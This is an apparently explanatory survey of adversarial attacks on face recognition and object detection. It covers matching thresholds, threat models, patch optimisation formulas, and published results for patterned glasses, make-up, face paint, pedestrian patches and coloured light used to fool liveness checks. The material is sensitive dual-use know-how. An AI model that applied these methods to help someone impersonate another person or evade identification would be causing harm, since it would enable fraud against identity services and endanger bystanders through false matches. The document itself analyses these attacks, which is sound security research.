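# Adversarial attacks on face recognition and object detection in use: attackers, threat levels and harms

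## How face recognition and object detection work in use, and where they can be attacked

Face recognition automatically identifies a person from an image of their face. Object detection finds and names things in an image, such as a pedestrian, a lorry or a stop sign. Neural networks now do both tasks. They are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Banks and phone makers use face recognition to check customers, border posts use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces use it to search collections of photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use the technology every day. Driver-assistance systems, traffic cameras and surveillance networks use object detection.

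An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, often without a person noticing anything unusual. In the physical world, it is often an adversarial patch, a printed pattern on or near an object that the attacker has optimised to mislead a model. Research on such attacks mostly measures model-level success, meaning that the model errs on single images. System-level success means that the whole product does the wrong thing, such as opening an account for an impostor or driving past a stop sign. This is harder to achieve because the product's other components affect whether the model's error changes what the product does.

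### From a face to a decision

Suppose someone opens a bank account by phone. The app asks for a photograph of an identity card and then a short video of the applicant's face. Software finds the face in the frame, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual chain as a camera, a pre-processing module that aligns the face and removes noise, and a model that turns the result into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The portrait on the identity card goes through the same steps, and the system compares the two embeddings.

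The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity. If f(a) and f(b) are the embeddings of images a and b, the score is

s(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖)

The similarity score s equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Training raises the score for two pictures of the same person and lowers it for pictures of different people, and what the model learns also works on faces outside the training set. The system accepts a pair as a match if s reaches a threshold that the vendor or operator set in advance.

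An attack on the model alone therefore has to move the score s across that threshold. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be accepted as a chosen other person and has to raise the score against that person's embedding. In dodging, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised and has to lower the score against their own enrolled picture. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier.

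Even when nobody is attacking the system, no threshold removes both kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs, two images of the same person, that it wrongly rejects. The Federation of American Scientists reports that on police mugshots, the best algorithm as of 30 March 2026 missed one genuine pair in 500 at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between different people. Accuracy also depends heavily on image quality. The algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about one genuine pair in 30 when matching kiosk pictures to visa photographs.

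The threshold in a product may be much looser than the one in a test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the one-to-one test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a default false match rate of one in a million. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US rules for identity services, set a maximum of one in 10,000. An altered face that passes the looser threshold may fail the stricter one, so a published attack success rate means little without the threshold used.

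Face comparison alone cannot distinguish a face from a good photograph of it. Remote systems therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs to a live person in front of the camera. Active checks require the user to do something, such as turn the head, while passive checks only analyse the image. For remote checks, NIST requires an acceptance rate below 7 per cent for impostors who present something false to the camera. Allowing retries weakens this limit. With five independent attempts, a mask that passes 7 times in 100 would pass at least once in about 30 per cent of cases. The real figure is probably lower, because a mask that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason, but limiting retries is clearly part of the defence.

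The decision comes next, and it seldom rests on the face alone. NIST's guidelines also call for a check of death records, and recommend checking whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to a new user or device and whether the device looks suspicious. An impostor whose face clears the threshold can still fail the phone number check.

### One comparison or a hundred thousand

The bank's check is verification, or one-to-one matching: is this the person on the card? Identification, or one-to-many search, compares one picture with every face in an enrolled collection, which specialists call the gallery. The arithmetic changes at once. If each comparison has a false match rate of one in a million and the gallery holds 100,000 faces, then

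100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1

false matches per search on average, or about one for every ten searches of people who are not in the gallery. At the one-in-10,000 rate that suffices for verification, the same search would return ten wrong people. Galleries also grow far beyond that size. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested algorithms on 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, and at that size even one in a million gives about twelve false matches per search.

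Operators of large galleries therefore need much stricter thresholds. In the mugshot test that the Federation of American Scientists describes, the best system falsely identified someone in about one in 300 searches of 1.6 million mugshots, or roughly one false match per 500 million comparisons. For identity services that use one-to-many search, NIST limits false results to one in 1,000 searches and forbids them to reject an applicant based on a search result until a person has reviewed it. NIST gives twins as an example of what can go wrong.

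These are averages over a population, and rates differ widely between groups. The Federation cites a NIST comparison in which the top algorithm of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation notes that the groups were small and the ratio is noisy. Still, an impostor who resembles the target in age, sex and origin starts much closer to the threshold than the average rate suggests.

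NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two search modes. In identification mode, the threshold is above zero and the system may return nobody. In investigation mode, the threshold is zero, so the system always returns a list of the most similar faces for a human examiner to review. Police often use this second mode to search for a suspect. To evade it, a dodger must rank below enough strangers to drop off the list, not just score below a fixed threshold. Because the list always contains somebody, other people risk appearing on it. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it may seem because, as the Federation notes, the software is often more accurate than people and its errors occur in the hard cases.

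### From a camera frame to an alarm or a brake

An object detector takes in a whole frame and outputs a set of boxes. Each box has a position, a class ("person", "stop sign") and a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below a threshold. Several boxes usually remain around the same object. Most convolutional detectors remove the extras with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. Detectors measure overlap as intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.

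Duplicate removal deletes a detected box when its overlap with another box exceeds a set limit. Two boxes of 100 square units each that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim et al., 2026) lists the limits used by well-known trackers. BoT-SORT, with a limit of 0.65, would delete one of these boxes, while ByteTrack, with 0.70, would keep both. Newer detectors skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu et al., 2026) presents a member of the YOLO family, the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry, that learns to output one box per object, so an attack that relies on disrupting duplicate removal would not work on it.

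Attacks on object detectors have three possible aims. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) defines two of them. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object of the attacker's choosing where there is none. An attacker can hide an object by pushing either the box's confidence or the probability of the correct class below the threshold. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) adds the older aim of miscategorisation, which also applies to plain image classifiers. In a detector, the box remains but has the wrong label.

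Most systems follow objects over time, so a single frame rarely decides the result. In the scheme Yang and colleagues describe, the tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, matches the predictions with the detector's new boxes, and extends the tracks that fit. Two settings matter most to an attacker. The first is the minimum number of consecutive frames in which the detector must find an object before a new track counts. The second is the maximum number of frames for which the tracker keeps an existing track without any detection.

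The first setting matters more than it may seem. Suppose a patch hides a person in 90 per cent of frames, the camera delivers 30 frames a second, and the frames are independent of one another. A rule that raises an alarm on any single detection fires after 10 frames on average, a third of a second. If the tracker requires three detections in a row, the average wait is 1,110 frames, or 37 seconds, and the person may well have left. With a patch that works in only half the frames, that wait is 14 frames. Real frames are not independent, because a patch that works at one angle keeps working until the angle changes, so the exact figures don't carry over to real systems. But an attack with the same model-level rate can still fail or succeed depending on this setting, which most experiments on detectors leave out.

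The second setting favours the defender because a system that tolerates 30 missed frames can keep an existing track through a one-second gap. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a practical attack has to work on most frames, and across changing distances, angles and light. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, make the same point about surveillance, where losing a person in one frame has little effect if the system recovers the identity later. They also note that many night-time systems combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, so a pattern printed to fool the ordinary camera may not affect the thermal one.

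Tracking is partly a defence, but it also adds failures of its own, including persistent ghost objects and identity switches, in which one person's track passes to another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tracking that alters only a few frames and causes a long-lasting error.

In the last step, a rule or a person acts on the system's output. A car's software brakes, with no time for a person to review the decision. A number-plate system adds an entry to a log that an officer may read weeks later. A surveillance system may alert a guard, who can look at the picture and see a man in an unusual pullover.

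### Where an attacker can act

Both paths offer the same five places.

| Place | Face recognition | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Printed photograph, replayed video, mask, make-up, patterned glasses | Patch on a sign, patterned or heated clothing |
| The camera | Modified capture device | Spoofed or jammed sensor |
| Software between camera and model | Forged video from a virtual camera | Frames altered on their way to the detector |
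| Enrolled data | Blended passport photograph, swapped template | Altered watch list, for example of number plates |
| The model | Poisoned training data, hidden trigger | Poisoned training data, hidden trigger |

A presentation attack shows something false to a real camera. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard on the subject, divides these attackers into impostors and concealers, which closely matches the division between impersonation and dodging. An injection attack feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's output. The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so a product can pass a test under it and still be open to injection.

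Wang and colleagues class an attack as digital if it changes pixels after the camera has captured them, and as physical if it changes what the camera captures. Outside the laboratory, a digital attacker must also inject the altered pixels into the system. This is conceivable on a customer's own phone, which the attacker may own and control. On a police camera, the attacker must first break into the network or the device. NIST states that face comparison does not prevent injection and that liveness checks help only in part, and it requires services to look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered device. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported in 2026 that the Kantara Initiative, a certification body, had turned the new rules into criteria that an assessor can check.

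Attackers can also target the enrolled data, though this takes longer. In a morph, software aligns the facial landmarks of two people and blends the pixels in a chosen proportion. If the result is used as a passport photo, both people may match it. The model itself is vulnerable when the operator gets it, or its training data, from someone else. The supplier can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain pattern appears in the picture and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

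Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva (2023), in *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems*, compare three published maps of a biometric system, which mark eight, eleven and nine points of attack. In the map with nine, only one point is at the sensor. The others include the stored templates, the comparison score and the final decision, which an intruder can change from "no" to "yes" without an adversarial example. Maple and colleagues rate presentation attacks as needing little skill, attacks on templates and models as intermediate, and attacks on hardware, transmission and storage as advanced. The advanced rating may be out of date for injection, since NIST in 2025 described forged media from generative AI as increasingly effective and available. Their finding that presentation attacks are the most persistent threat rests on a count of papers from 2018 to 2021, so it may reflect what researchers chose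 to study.

### Threat models and the people involved

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can afford. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For systems in use, it helps to split capability into access, skill and money, and to add the risk of being caught.

An attacker's goal determines what counts as success and which other methods they would consider. For example, someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down. An attacker's access may be limited to a few seconds in front of a camera, or it may allow unlimited trials at home on their own phone. The risk of being caught depends on who is watching. Large patterned glasses are cheap, but staff at a border gate may question the wearer. Because of this risk, Dela Cruz and colleagues treat a conspicuous patch and a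 garment that its wearer can switch on at will as different threat models, even if both defeat the same detector.

In a NIST presentation, Vassilev labels three levels of attacker knowledge white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input moves the output most. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, such as which public model the vendor started from. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and a commercial product may return only "accepted" or "try again". Black-box attackers usually get round this with a transfer attack, in which they build the adversarial example on a surrogate model that they own and know fully, then use it on the target. Wang and colleagues consider white-box access often impractical in real settings, so whether attacks transfer is central to any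 claim about deployed products.

Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt, which can be one digital image, one video frame, one walk past a camera or one complete application for an account. A 90 per cent success rate on single digital images is therefore very weak evidence of the rate for complete account applications.

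Several parties besides the attacker and the target have something at stake. The operator runs the system and usually bears the first loss. The vendor, who built it, has a reputation to protect and may be the only party able to repair the model. Enrolled people, whose faces are in the database, cannot change their faces as they could a password, and Maple and colleagues warn that a compromised database may force every user to enrol again. Public authorities operate police and border systems and regulate the systems that others run. Insurers pay for some of the losses and can make protection a condition of cover.

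False face matches can harm bystanders who never agreed to take part. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a mistaken face match. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted innocent customers because of bad matches. It attributes these cases to poor images, software errors and careless use, with no attacker involved. An attacker who caused a false match to a stranger would put that person at the same risk.

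## Laboratory experiments on recognition models

Researchers usually start with white-box access, which suits an attacker best. Finding an adversarial example is then an ordinary optimisation problem, similar to training, except that the attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts an image until the model gives the wrong answer.

### How attackers compute a pattern

Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, state the problem in a form that covers most published attacks on face recognition. Let x be a photograph of the attacker, δ the change to it, and M a mask that equals 1 where the attacker may alter the image and 0 everywhere else. In terms of the similarity score s, an impersonator who wants to match the target's picture t looks for

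max over δ of s(x + Mδ, t), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

and a dodger who wants to stop matching their own enrolled picture r looks for

min over δ of s(x + Mδ, r), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The bound ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. In an attack on the whole image, M is 1 everywhere and ε is so small that a person sees no difference. In a patch attack, M is 1 only in a small region and ε is large enough for the attacker to replace the pixels there.

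The attacker solves this in small steps. They use the model's parameters to compute a gradient, which shows how fast the score changes as each colour value increases. They then move every value slightly in the direction that helps the attack and bring any value that has passed the bound back within it. They repeat this process, with a new gradient each time, typically for dozens or hundreds of rounds.

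Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. A colour image of a face, 112 pixels square, has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 inputs. Suppose that the score were a plain weighted sum of those inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the weights had an average size of 0.001. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 2/255 and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

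37,632 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.295

Two strangers who scored 0.10 now score 0.395, above a threshold of 0.35. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.0015, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. By the same arithmetic, an attacker confined to a patch covering 5 per cent of the image can alter only about 1,882 inputs and must change each by 40/255 to get the same effect. Anyone can see a change that large. Real networks are not linear, so the approximation holds only for small steps and the attacker recomputes the gradient at each one.

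An image that succeeds at impersonation may still match the attacker, and so fail at dodging. If the embeddings of attacker and target are at right angles, an embedding halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so at a threshold of 0.35 it matches both people. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that in black-box tests, most images that succeeded at impersonation failed at dodging. This may not matter to an account thief, but it matters to someone on a watch list who is trying to avoid being recognized.

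To hide an object, the attacker lowers the detector's confidence instead. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, minimise

L = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability, according to the detector, that candidate box i contains an object. The maximum is a sensible target because one surviving box is enough to reveal the person. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, minimise the average confidence of the "person" boxes and add two further terms. One penalises boxes that sit on the person's true position, and the other penalises confident boxes that overlap one another, which is meant to upset duplicate removal. The reasoning behind this last term is doubtful, since boxes that move apart are more likely to survive duplicate removal.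 But the formula also multiplies each overlap by the two boxes' confidence scores, so it may work mainly by lowering those. In their tests, the attack weakened whenever they left out any of the three terms.

### What printing adds

A digital attacker controls every pixel that reaches the model. A printed pattern has to pass through a printer, a stretch of air and a camera, and Wang and colleagues list what each can spoil: the printer's resolution, the ink the material holds, the light, the viewing angle, the distance and the camera's own quality. Attackers therefore optimise a pattern p for its average effect over many simulated conditions:

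min over p of E[L(t(x, p))] + λ₁ · TV(p) + λ₂ · NPS(p)

Here L is the attack's loss, t is a random combination of rotation, scaling, brightness and noise, and E is the average over such combinations, known as expectation over transformation. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is included to favour smooth patterns, because printers and cameras lose fine detail. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much attack strength the attacker trades for a pattern that survives printing.

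Such requirements do not reliably weaken a patch in digital tests. Each one narrows the choice of patterns, which should in principle make the patch weaker, but the search for patterns is too rough for this to happen every time. When Bagley and colleagues dropped the printability term from an older method, the patch became weaker even in digital tests.

Distance is harder to plan for, because a patch fills fewer pixels the further away it is, and neighbouring colours blend together. Bagley and colleagues divide the patch into cells of uniform colour and adjust the cells' boundaries and colours during the optimisation, so that the pattern depends less on detail that blending destroys.

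### The founding experiments

The two terms for smoothness and printability come from *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. They wanted frames that an off-the-shelf printer could produce, as they recalled in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018). They cut out the printed frame and fixed it to an ordinary pair of glasses, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). Boing Boing (2016) reported that a white man wearing such frames passed as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87 per cent accuracy. The researchers had built the recognition system themselves, and the main experiments were white-box. The frames were conspicuous, and Wang and colleagues note that the method later failed against stronger face models.

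In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea to road signs, using stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign. In 2019 Thys and colleagues made a printed patch that a person holds in front of the body to evade a person detector. Bagley and colleagues have since rerun that method on a standard set of pedestrian photographs. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the people and raises fewer false alarms. They treated the detector's output on unpatched pictures as correct, so its score without a patch was 100 by definition. The patch lowered the score to 25, while a patch of random pixels lowered it to 92.

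Yan and colleagues also reran the method of Thys and colleagues on the same detector and the same collection of photographs, and got a score of 5.7. Because results from two laboratories can differ this much, a single figure for the strength of a published attack deserves little trust. Patch size may explain part of the difference, since Yan and colleagues found that larger patches work better.

In AdvHat, Komkov and Petiushko attacked ArcFace, a widely used public face model, with a printed patch on a hat. They added a step that maps the flat patch onto the picture of the wearer, so the optimisation could allow for the patch's position and shape. Wang and colleagues class the attack as white-box and note that it achieved only dodging.

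Later work measured how much less effective such attacks are in the physical world. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), volunteers wore printed stickers to impersonate three chosen people. On average, they succeeded half as often as the same attack did digitally. Patterned glasses from a competing method worked digitally but failed once printed. The researchers attributed this to the small area of the frames and to better-trained face models. Unexpectedly, attackers who looked straight into the camera hardly ever succeeded against ArcFace.

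Ordinary-looking make-up worked better in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), in which researchers computed where to apply it and filmed the participants with two cameras in a mock surveillance system, under black-box conditions. The system recognised them in 1.22 per cent of frames, compared with 33.73 per cent when they wore random make-up and 47.57 per cent when they wore none. It therefore missed them in more than half the frames even without make-up. At a rate of 1.22 per cent, the system would still have about a 71 per cent chance of recognising a person at least once in 100 frames, if frames were independent. The outcome therefore depends on how many matches the operator requires before acting.

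### Why patterns transfer, and why they lose strength

An outsider rarely has access to the target model and so depends on a transfer attack, which is developed on a different model. Such attacks often work to some degree because networks trained for the same task on similar images rely on similar features.

The linear example shows why an attack can transfer from a surrogate to a target and why its effect is limited. Suppose that the surrogate's weight and the target's weight have the same sign for 60 per cent of the inputs. The attacker's changes then raise the target's score at those inputs and lower it at the other 40 per cent, so the score rises by only 0.059, a fifth of 0.295. The strangers who started at 0.10 stay well below the threshold. To recover the full effect, the attacker needs changes five times as large, 10/255 instead of 2/255, and these are easier to notice.

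Attackers can make a pattern developed on surrogate models more likely to fool the target model. They can optimise it against several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that a pattern that fools four models will probably fool a fifth. They can also average the gradient over past steps, or randomly resize and shift the image in each round, so that the pattern does not depend on the quirks of one model.

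Tong and colleagues tested dodging against five face models under four assumptions about what the attacker knows, to measure how much that knowledge helps. They used several surrogates wherever the architecture (the layout of the network) was unknown. The table shows the success rates in per cent against ArcFace101, the most robust of the five in most settings, which they had trained to name 100 people. The test used one photograph of each person, and an attack counts as a success if the model fails to name the person correctly.

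| Attack | Knows nothing | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on whole image | 81 | 78 | 86 | 96 |
| Eyeglass frames | 3 | 3 | 26 | 98 |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 4 | 4 | 8 | 95 |
| Patterned face mask | 26 | 36 | 54 | 99 |

Wearable patterns work far better when the attacker has full knowledge of the model than when they have none. Knowing the architecture also helps the attacker much more than knowing the training data, which should concern vendors who build on a well-known public network. Noise added to the whole image transfers between models far better than wearable patterns do, but outside the laboratory it requires an injection attack.

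Real products compare embeddings rather than choosing from a fixed list of names. Tong and colleagues tested two older models, VGGFace and FaceNet, by comparing embeddings, with a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. When the attacker had no knowledge of the model, dodging with eyeglass frames succeeded in 79 per cent of cases against VGGFace and 54 per cent against FaceNet. These figures are probably too high for real glasses, because the researchers drew the patterns into the photographs and printed none. The figures also include any genuine pairs that the model would have rejected without an attack.

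Such patterns would be easier to sell if one pattern worked for many faces. When a single pattern had to work for 20 different faces, the success rate of attackers with full knowledge of ArcFace101 fell from 98 to 2 per cent for glasses, but only from 99 to 67 per cent for face masks.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent black-box test, a competition reported by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, teams were invited to submit face models that would withstand attack. The organisers computed adversarial noise using ArcFace as the surrogate, then tested the entries with 44,000 dodging images and 220,000 impersonation images based on good-quality photographs like those in visa applications. They also included two crude kinds of damage that need no model, a grid of black lines and corruption of the most significant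 bits of each pixel. The table gives success rates in per cent for the two best teams' leading entries. The last row gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent.

| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging, computed noise (two methods) | 14 and 41 | 21 and 28 |
| Impersonation, computed noise (same two) | 6 and 20 | 11 and 14 |
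| Dodging, black grid | 71 | 73 |
| Dodging, corrupted bits | 82 | 100 |
| Equal error rate without attack | 4 | 13 |

The impersonation rates look modest, especially when compared with the last row. If both figures use a similar threshold, a model that confuses 4 per cent of strangers without any attack does only slightly worse when 6 per cent of attacks succeed. Another entry had an equal error rate of 39 per cent on clean pictures, so we can learn almost nothing about attacks from its high attack rates. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is easier than impersonation and that current defences fail against structured damage. The second conclusion is true of these entries, but a black grid over a face is closer to covering the lens than to an adversarial example. The winning defence, from Team-Roma, simply blurred each picture before comparing it, which removed much of the computed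 noise.

The competition did not show which part of a face recognition system weakens an attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested one possible cause, the software that finds and crops the face. The experiments used ArcFace both to compute dodging noise and as the target, and changed only the face detector. Across 3,000 celebrity photographs, nearly every attack succeeded when attacker and target used the same detector. With different detectors, success fell to as low as 22 per cent, because a different crop shifts and rescales the noise before it reaches the model. The method used to resize the image made hardly any difference.

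The drop was uneven, however. Noise that one method computed with a popular detector called MTCNN still succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time against five of the six alternatives, and 66 per cent of the time against the sixth. Croft and colleagues raised that last figure to 90 per cent by optimising over several detectors at once. A careful attacker can therefore largely overcome the problem of unknown preprocessing. The attack was easier in the experiment than it would be for a real outsider, who would have to guess the face model as well as the detector. But the experiment also used a loose threshold, which accepted one in 20 pairs of strangers as matches and so made dodging harder.

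Impersonators must fool the recognition model while still letting the face detector find their face. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, found that large plain eyeglass frames lowered the detector's estimate that a face was present from 0.83 to 0.54 for one subject. When they optimised the frames against the detector and the face model together, the estimate rose to 0.87 and the impersonation still worked. The overall success rate was 100 per cent for four of the five subjects and 67 per cent for the fifth. This was a white-box test on digital images, but it shows that adding a second component does not in itself stop an attacker who knows both.

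All these tests altered digital images. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted real faces, and their results give the clearest recent measure of how much effect an attack loses when it moves from digital images to real faces. They restricted the pattern to stripes or chevrons and optimised only width, angle and colour, so that a person could paint it in five to ten minutes and one design would suit every face. They first used an image generator, GPT-5.2, to add the patterns to photographs, then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 pictures in five poses and at two distances. The figures below are the average share of same-person comparisons that ten face models got right.

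| Condition | Generated images | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best optimised pattern | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Without paint, the models got 99.5 per cent of comparisons right on the volunteers. The best pattern caused errors in about a fifth of comparisons on real faces, compared with nearly three-quarters on the generated images. Random paint alone accounted for about five percentage points of the errors on real faces. Results varied widely between models. One version of FaceNet recognised only 48.7 per cent of the painted pairs, while several stronger models stayed above 94 per cent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues worked in good, even light and photographed each person on a single day, which favours the models, so the pattern might work better against a street camera.

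### Patches against person detectors

Detector studies show a similar loss, but their measures make it harder to express as a rate. A low average precision does not give the share of people the detector missed, because it also depends on false alarms and on how the detector ranks its boxes.

Bagley and colleagues computed their patches on YOLOv2, an old detector that they chose for comparison with earlier work. Their best patch cut average precision there from 100 to 16. On models that the patch had never met, the damage varied with the size and design of the network:

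| Detector | Best patch for YOLOv2 | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 16 | 92 |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 34 | 92 |
| DETR, a transformer | 51 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 71 | 95 |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 78 | 88 |

The optimised patch lowered the performance of the largest YOLOv5 model by only ten points more than random pixels did. For DETR, more than two-fifths of the apparent effect came from the presence of any patch. Without a random-pixel control, researchers would attribute the whole effect to the attack.

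For the physical test, the researchers showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures of celebrities, which kept pose, position and light the same for every patch. At distances of two to nine metres, the new patches mostly beat the older one, but their performance jumped erratically from one distance to another. On real people who moved and turned, the patches failed in most of the positions tried. The researchers also ran the physical test against unknown detectors and decided that the results "were not good enough to be reported". This admission is valuable because such results are seldom published, and an outsider attacking a real camera would have to both print a patch and fool an unknown detector.

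Yan and colleagues report far more effective patches. When they computed and tested a patch on the same model, average precision fell to 0.9 for YOLOv2, 7 for the much newer YOLOv9 and 28 for Faster R-CNN. Across all pairings of eight detectors on the pedestrian photographs, average precision never exceeded 45. They also printed patches 24 centimetres square and reported high success on volunteers at distances of up to 1.5 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees, with 20 trials at each combination. Because the distances were so short, this result is compatible with the failures that Bagley and colleagues saw at longer range. Few surveillance cameras hang within 1.5 metres of the people they film.

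### From a research model to a product

A white-box experiment can prove that a weakness exists by finding one altered face that crosses the threshold within the stated limit, and the gradient shows why it does. Tong and colleagues treat the white-box result as a lower bound on a model's robustness. A vendor can use it in the same way to compare two models or check whether retraining has helped.

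A laboratory experiment on a recognition model cannot settle whether a product fails. A product may crop the face differently, check for signs of life or ask for a second attempt, and almost none of these experiments included such steps. When researchers took road-sign attacks from models to commercial cars, the attacks succeeded less often. The match threshold is usually different too. Tong and colleagues used one that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of strangers as the same person, ten times the maximum that NIST sets for identity services, so an impersonation that passes in such a test could fail in a bank's app. A stricter threshold also makes dodging easier, so a laboratory test can underestimate how often dodging succeeds. Several of the painted volunteers told Borsukiewicz and colleagues that Face ID would no longer unlock their phones. The researchers suspect a strict threshold, although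 they did not set this up as a test.

The experiments do not show whether people would have reason to use these attacks outside the laboratory. A person trying to avoid a camera takes a risk and can consider easier options, while volunteers who wear patterned glasses in a laboratory do neither. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that in most situations covering the face would give simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint.

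## Tests of commercial face recognition and identity checks

Researchers who attack a commercial product cannot choose its threshold or face detector, and they often see only its final decision. Their results are closer than laboratory results to what a real attacker would encounter, but they are harder to get because vendors charge for queries and limit how many one account may send. Most of the studies below attacked a research system at length and a commercial one briefly, so the highest success rate in a paper is usually for the research system.

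The products also cover different parts of an identity check. A face comparison service takes two pictures and returns a score. An anti-spoofing product is a liveness check sold separately. An access-control terminal, the kind of box mounted beside an office door, does both.

### Coloured light on a printed photograph

A liveness check is meant to reject a printed photograph of another person held up to the camera. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, got prints past such a check by shining coloured light on them, an attack they called AdvColor. Trial and error is practical because the attacker chooses only three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue, while an attack on pixels involves tens of thousands. The search keeps 30 candidate colours and repeatedly moves each one towards the best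 colours found so far. The attack is black-box because it uses only the check's verdict of "genuine" or "spoof" on each picture.

Cao and colleagues attacked a pipeline they had assembled from public parts: a research anti-spoofing model, a model that rejects poor pictures, and an open-source face matcher. Their search for a colour that would still work under changes of angle, brightness and blur took an average of 24,315 queries per picture. They then printed the photographs, lit them with a lamp and photographed them with a phone. The anti-spoofing model passed 7 per cent of the prints in ordinary light and 96 per cent in coloured light at the best distance and angle.

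They report a success rate of 88 per cent for the whole pipeline, which they define as the share of pictures that matched the right person among those that had already passed the anti-spoofing and quality checks. If they applied this definition literally, at most 84 per cent of all attempts succeeded (0.96 × 0.88). That is still very high for equipment that cost less than $38. The search also kept arriving at the same few colours, so an attacker could reuse them. One shade of purple fooled the anti-spoofing model in 95 per cent of pictures when the lamp stood 30 degrees to the side, but in only 60 per cent when the camera was at that angle.

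Commercial products did much better. Cao and colleagues could not run thousands of queries against them, so they took 500 photographs under randomly chosen colours and submitted those to two anti-spoofing products. Company A's product accepted 10.6 per cent and company B's 3.2 per cent. It is hard to attribute these acceptances to the coloured light, because Cao and colleagues give no rate for plain prints on either product, and the research model accepted 7 per cent of plain prints, which lies between the two figures. The rates still matter where a product allows retries, since an attacker who made five independent attempts would get past company A's check about 43 per cent of the time.

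An attacker who optimised the colour for a given product might succeed more often, but part of the products' resistance did not come from the anti-spoofing model. Commercial services may require the picture to include the area around the face, which exposes the edge of the paper. Company B's product often rejected pictures in coloured light before they reached the model. A simple lighting check like this may help more than improving the model. When Cao and colleagues retrained the research model on coloured pictures, the simulated attack still fooled it 85 per cent of the time, down from 100.

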